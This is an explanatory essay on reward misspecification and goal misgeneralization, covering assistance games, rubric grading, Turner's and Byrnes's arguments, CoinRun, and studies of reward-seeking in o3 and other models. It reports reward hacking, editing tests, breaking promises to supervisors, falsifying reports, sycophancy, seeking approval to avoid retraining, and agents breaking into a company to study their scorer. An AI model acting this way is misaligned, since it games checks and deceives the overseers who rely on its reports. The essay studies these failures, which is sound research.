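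She adds a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is building as if she were alone calculates that someone who wanted the other shape would have made this move half the time. If the robot gave her shape a probability of b before the move, it now gives that shape a probability of 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 30% rises only to 46%, so the robot continues with the wrong shape. Adding a block on top would have made the robot more confident in the wrong shape. When the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move she makes can stop the robot from completing it.

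Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that interprets the person's moves as deliberate signals. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have done better to add the block on top, so the robot can infer her goal from a block at the side. They prove that this works in a class of problems where one move can identify the goal, but calculating the best strategies for an assistance game is intractable in general. Other researchers have argued that such a robot may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether the person means to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more readily to what she does.

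A robot that learns from several people also has to combine goals that conflict. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here, and that people may have a reason to misrepresent what they want. For example, if one person likes a room at 20 degrees, another likes 24, and the robot sets the average of what they show it, the first can get 20 by acting as if she wanted 16. Fickinger and colleagues study whether this incentive is weaker when pretending leaves the person worse off, as it would if she had to sit in a room at 16 degrees to show that preference.

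Unlike a fixed reward, an assistance game gives a machine a reason to accept correction. But the designer has to supply a list of possible goals and a model of how people act on them. An error in either can be as harmful as an error in a written reward, and harder to notice while the machine still defers to people.

### Principles and rubrics

Developers of language models can also state the objective in ordinary language and have another model apply it. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, developers write a list of principles. A model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices train a reward model much as human choices would. A rubric is more specific, listing the features that a good answer to a particular request should have and the points for each. A grader model then awards the points.

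A rubric for answering a question about a headache might give 3 points for asking when the headache began, 5 for naming the signs that need urgent care and 2 for plain language. A designer can read this rubric, argue about it with a doctor and change it in a minute, which they can't do with the millions of numbers inside a reward model. But an answer that meets all three criteria and then lists 30 irrelevant diseases also earns all 10 points. If the designer subtracts 4 points for irrelevant material, that answer's score drops to 6, but the grader then has to decide what is irrelevant.

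The 2025 and 2026 experiments on factual answers and clinical notes used rewards of this kind. For notes on Thai consultations, rewarding completeness and accuracy produced notes that covered more of the facts. For factual answers, the model was rewarded for truth and detail, and it met both criteria with true statements that were barely relevant to the question. Rewarding relevance instead of detail largely solved this.

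Ordinary language therefore made it easier to name the missing quality and add it to the score, but it did not help anyone notice beforehand that the quality was missing. The results depend on models as judges, so they may overstate the improvement if those judges share the graders' blind spots.

Written principles leave other decisions to the grader as well. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" conflict when someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and a list containing both doesn't specify how much detail to give. That depends on the grader's training, much of which may have come from people comparing answers. The designer has then moved the difficult part of the objective into another model, where it is harder to inspect.

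Developers can also give the system the rules as instructions. An explicit ban worked well in the sales test, but general reminders not to cheat were less reliable, and Claude Opus 5 wrote out the right rule before breaking it. A model may state a principle without following it, so a grader that rewards good statements of principle could miss the rule-breaking.

Using better language models as graders does not solve the problem, because the systems being trained improve too. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their case studies that large pretrained models have not removed the old failures and can make them worse.

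How much a rubric helps depends largely on the evidence the grader can see. A grader that saw only the final report would have given full marks for thoroughness to the coding agents that falsely claimed a complete review, much as the evaluators approved of the robot hand. If the grader also had a record of every file an agent opened, it could have checked the claim, but not whether the agent had understood the files.

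## What the trained system comes to pursue

A grader with a record of every file an agent opened can reward the agent for reading them all. The record doesn't show whether the agent read them to give its developers a careful review or because it expected the grader to check. An agent with either motive would earn the same reward in training, but the two might behave differently on a job where nobody keeps a record. Training selects behaviour by its score, so the resulting system may pursue the score, the intended goal, or something else that happened to accompany both.

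### Reward as reinforcement

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained systems probably won't make reward their main goal. By his definition, a system pursues reward if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather press its own reward button than put rubbish in a bin.

The argument starts from the fact that a policy-gradient update such as REINFORCE uses the reward to change the weights, but the policy need not receive the reward as an input. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were about recognising rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button,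 because training has never strengthened a plan to do so. If the robot aims for clean floors, it has a reason not to press the button, because the reward would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

Turner argues that training favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it favours pursuing reward itself. This answers the objection that training favours systems that earn a lot of reward, and a system that pursues reward should earn the most. If a system is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there, systems that pursue reward, exits or red things all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

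Some learning methods provably reach the highest-scoring behaviour, which could include pressing the button, but the proofs Turner has in mind require the system to try everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that a robot that pressed the button by chance early in training would become more likely to press it again, and he suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of pressing it.

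In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world. He also allows that reward can become a goal. If a system already acts on the thought that something will earn reward, the reward strengthens that thought too. Training on many kinds of task could encourage this. With 100 kinds, a habit of looking for rubbish might help in only one, but a habit of working out what earns reward could help in all of them. (The same training also favours systems that simply do each task.)

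Turner had not analysed systems that start as pretrained language models. This is a large gap, because pretraining exposes such a model to text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

### Systems that plan

Byrnes considers a different design in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026). The system imagines possible plans, and a learned value function estimates how much reward each would bring. The system carries out plans with high estimates, so it pursues whatever the value function rates highly. The reward function trains these estimates but doesn't evaluate the plans directly. For the system to pursue the intended goal, the reward has to match what the designers want (outer alignment) and the estimates have to match the reward (inner alignment).

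*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay, considers what the value function might learn if people rewarded a chatbot for being honest and helpful. It could learn to favour answers that match what the system has worked out to be true or what the user believes. Neither is much harder to learn, because a system that predicts users' replies needs to represent both. Suppose a user is mistaken about three questions in 100 and rewards only the answers he thinks are true. Honest answers earn 97 rewards and agreeable ones earn 100, so training moves the value function's estimates towards favouring agreement. The better the value function predicts reward, the more of the user's mistakes it includes. A system that plans using this value function could therefore end up pursuing reward itself, or something very close to it.

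Turner's conclusion doesn't apply to this design without further argument. However, a value function is most accurate in situations like those it was trained on, and its estimates may differ from the reward in other situations. Unlike this design, current language models have no separate part that scores plans, and they begin by imitating human text, which Byrnes considers the source of most of their ability. Neither argument therefore predicts what a language model will pursue after a long period of reinforcement learning.

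### Running past the coin

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably in levels that varied in every other way.

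The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They picked it up a little more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every level, so reward could not favour one over the other, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

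In another of their games, an agent trained with a correct reward still learned to treat a means as an end. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used one key. In training, chests outnumbered keys by two to one, so keys were always worth having. In the test, keys outnumbered chests by two to one, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had.

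More varied training can prevent the mistake. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it throughout the level. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied its position within a growing region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The designer also has to know which features to vary, which in the coin experiment means first suspecting that the agent might be following the coin's position.

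In some cases the right behaviour is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training didn't distinguish between the two.

The CoinRun agents were rewarded for getting the coin, but their policy had learned to go right. They also had a part that estimated future reward, and its estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, away from the place with the highest estimate. So a trained system may not have a single goal.

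### Wrong goal or wrong objective

The CoinRun failure differs from specification gaming in the reward it earns. The boat that circled in a lagoon scored highly under its training objective, while an agent that runs past the coin scores nothing. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to attribute bad behaviour to a faulty objective when it earns a high reward, and to a wrong goal when it is skilful but earns a low reward.

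One proposed test for whether behaviour is still goal-directed compares how probable the system's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a policy that kept going to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation soon becomes too hard to carry out in larger environments.

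An agent's behaviour doesn't always show whether it learned the wrong goal or was trained on the wrong objective. Suppose the designer of CoinRun had mistakenly written a reward of 10 for reaching the end wall instead of the coin. The coin was always at that wall in training, so the rewards would have been the same, and so would the trained agent. An observer who saw it run past a coin would need to read the reward function to know which mistake had occurred. Correcting the function would not be enough, because the rewards would stay the same until someone moved the coin.

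When a language model is in everyday use, there is usually no score to check. Suppose a model edits a user's tests so that its faulty code passes. The user can't tell from the edited file which of two explanations is right. Training may have rewarded such edits, which would be specification gaming. Or the training tests may have been complete and impossible to edit, so that only correct code earned reward, but the model learned to pursue passing tests instead of correct code.

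More than one goal can also fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for a tall wall rather than simply going right, and only the experiment with the passable wall ruled this out.

### Models that reason about their graders

Developers can read some of what a language model writes before it answers, and some models write about how they will be graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied this in o3 and newer models from OpenAI. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common during some training meant to increase capability, including in games and in tests of alignment.

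A model can think about its grader without pursuing the grader's approval, just as a student can wonder what the examiner wants and still care about the subject. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's own statements that metagaming does not in itself cause harm and that successful specification gaming stayed very rare over the same period of training. A model may also act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down.

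In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour followed. For example, they trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred comprehensions, a short way to build a list in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy wrote comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the copies' behaviour followed users' preferences instead.

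The documents had to say that the grader's preferences conflicted with someone else's. A model that learned only that the grader favoured comprehensions might write more of them because it assumed that users favoured them too. The researchers put the claims about preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a model may recognise a prompt containing them as a test.

The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

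They then tested four stages of a capability-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

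One experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Promises broken, early in training | Promises broken, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The difference between the rows is 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late. The late model already broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. But learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, even though the same documents said its developers wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a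 report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

These results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked, though such changes would not easily explain why the effect grew for the grader but hardly at all for the other parties. The researchers considered whether later versions were better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and concluded that this didn't account for the change.

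### What models learn from being rewarded for cheating

Training that rewards cheating makes models more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to edit the test files. When the choice was between comprehensions and loops, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

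In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported on models they had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which cheating earned reward. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, models that learned to cheat also became more likely to misbehave on requests unlike those in their training. Describing the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misbehaviour but did not reliably prevent it.

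The effect of the prompt supports Turner's account of reward. A model that cheats against its instructions and one that cheats with permission can take the same action and earn the same reward. If they then behave differently in other situations, the reward alone can't have determined what they learned. A plausible explanation is that reward strengthens disobedience in the first model but not in the second, which had permission to cheat.

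Permission to cheat seems to help less when it comes from documents the model read earlier. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a study by Jose and Stastny (2026) in which documents that presented cheating as acceptable did not prevent wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to cheat.

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether teaching a model good principles in advance would keep it from learning to cheat. They trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and tested it on tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. Without the constitution, the cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models with the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it.

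Some effects of the earlier training survived. In one test outside coding, the prompt reveals a crude scoring rule, such as counting words like "grateful" in a thank-you note. The models with the constitution exploited such rules less often than the original model did after the same training on cheating. A model can therefore pursue the score in one kind of task and show more restraint in another.

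### Do current systems pursue their score?

The o3 experiments are the strongest evidence that some do. They changed only what the model believed about the grader and the other party, and its behaviour followed the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that steering it away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. An incident outside the laboratory suggests the same. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, concluded that OpenAI agents which broke into an outside company seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how their scorer worked.

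This evidence counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive, but it fits his account of how reward works. A language model can reason about graders from the start of its training. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, reinforcement will strengthen it, just as he said reinforcement would strengthen the reasoning of a person who eats pizza because they expect it to be rewarding.

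Some of o3's behaviour comes close to meeting his definition. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, a hidden note showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of the model gave an even number. But Højmark and colleagues chose that example for its clarity. In their tests designed to reveal such behaviour, the early and late versions acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of cases.

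The evidence also does not show that released models share one general drive for a high score. The o3 versions had received no safety training, and such training may have weakened the tendency in released models or only hidden it. Such a drive should also appear wherever cheating would raise the score, but GPT-6 Sol cheated in every knowledge-work task in CheatBench and in none of the software tasks. Perhaps it had learned separate habits for different kinds of work, or estimated that cheating was more likely to be caught in some of them.

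A model that clearly follows its grader may do so for different reasons. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to avoid being retrained, so that it can pursue something else later. The method of Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish these motives, because the model follows the grader in both cases. The motives would lead to different behavior once the grader lost its power over the model, because a model that sought approval only to avoid retraining would no longer need it.

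Penalising bad behaviour in training, the usual remedy, may not change what such a model pursues. A model that loses reward for lying in a test may become more honest, or it may learn only that this kind of test checks for lies. Either way, its score would improve on the next test of the same kind.
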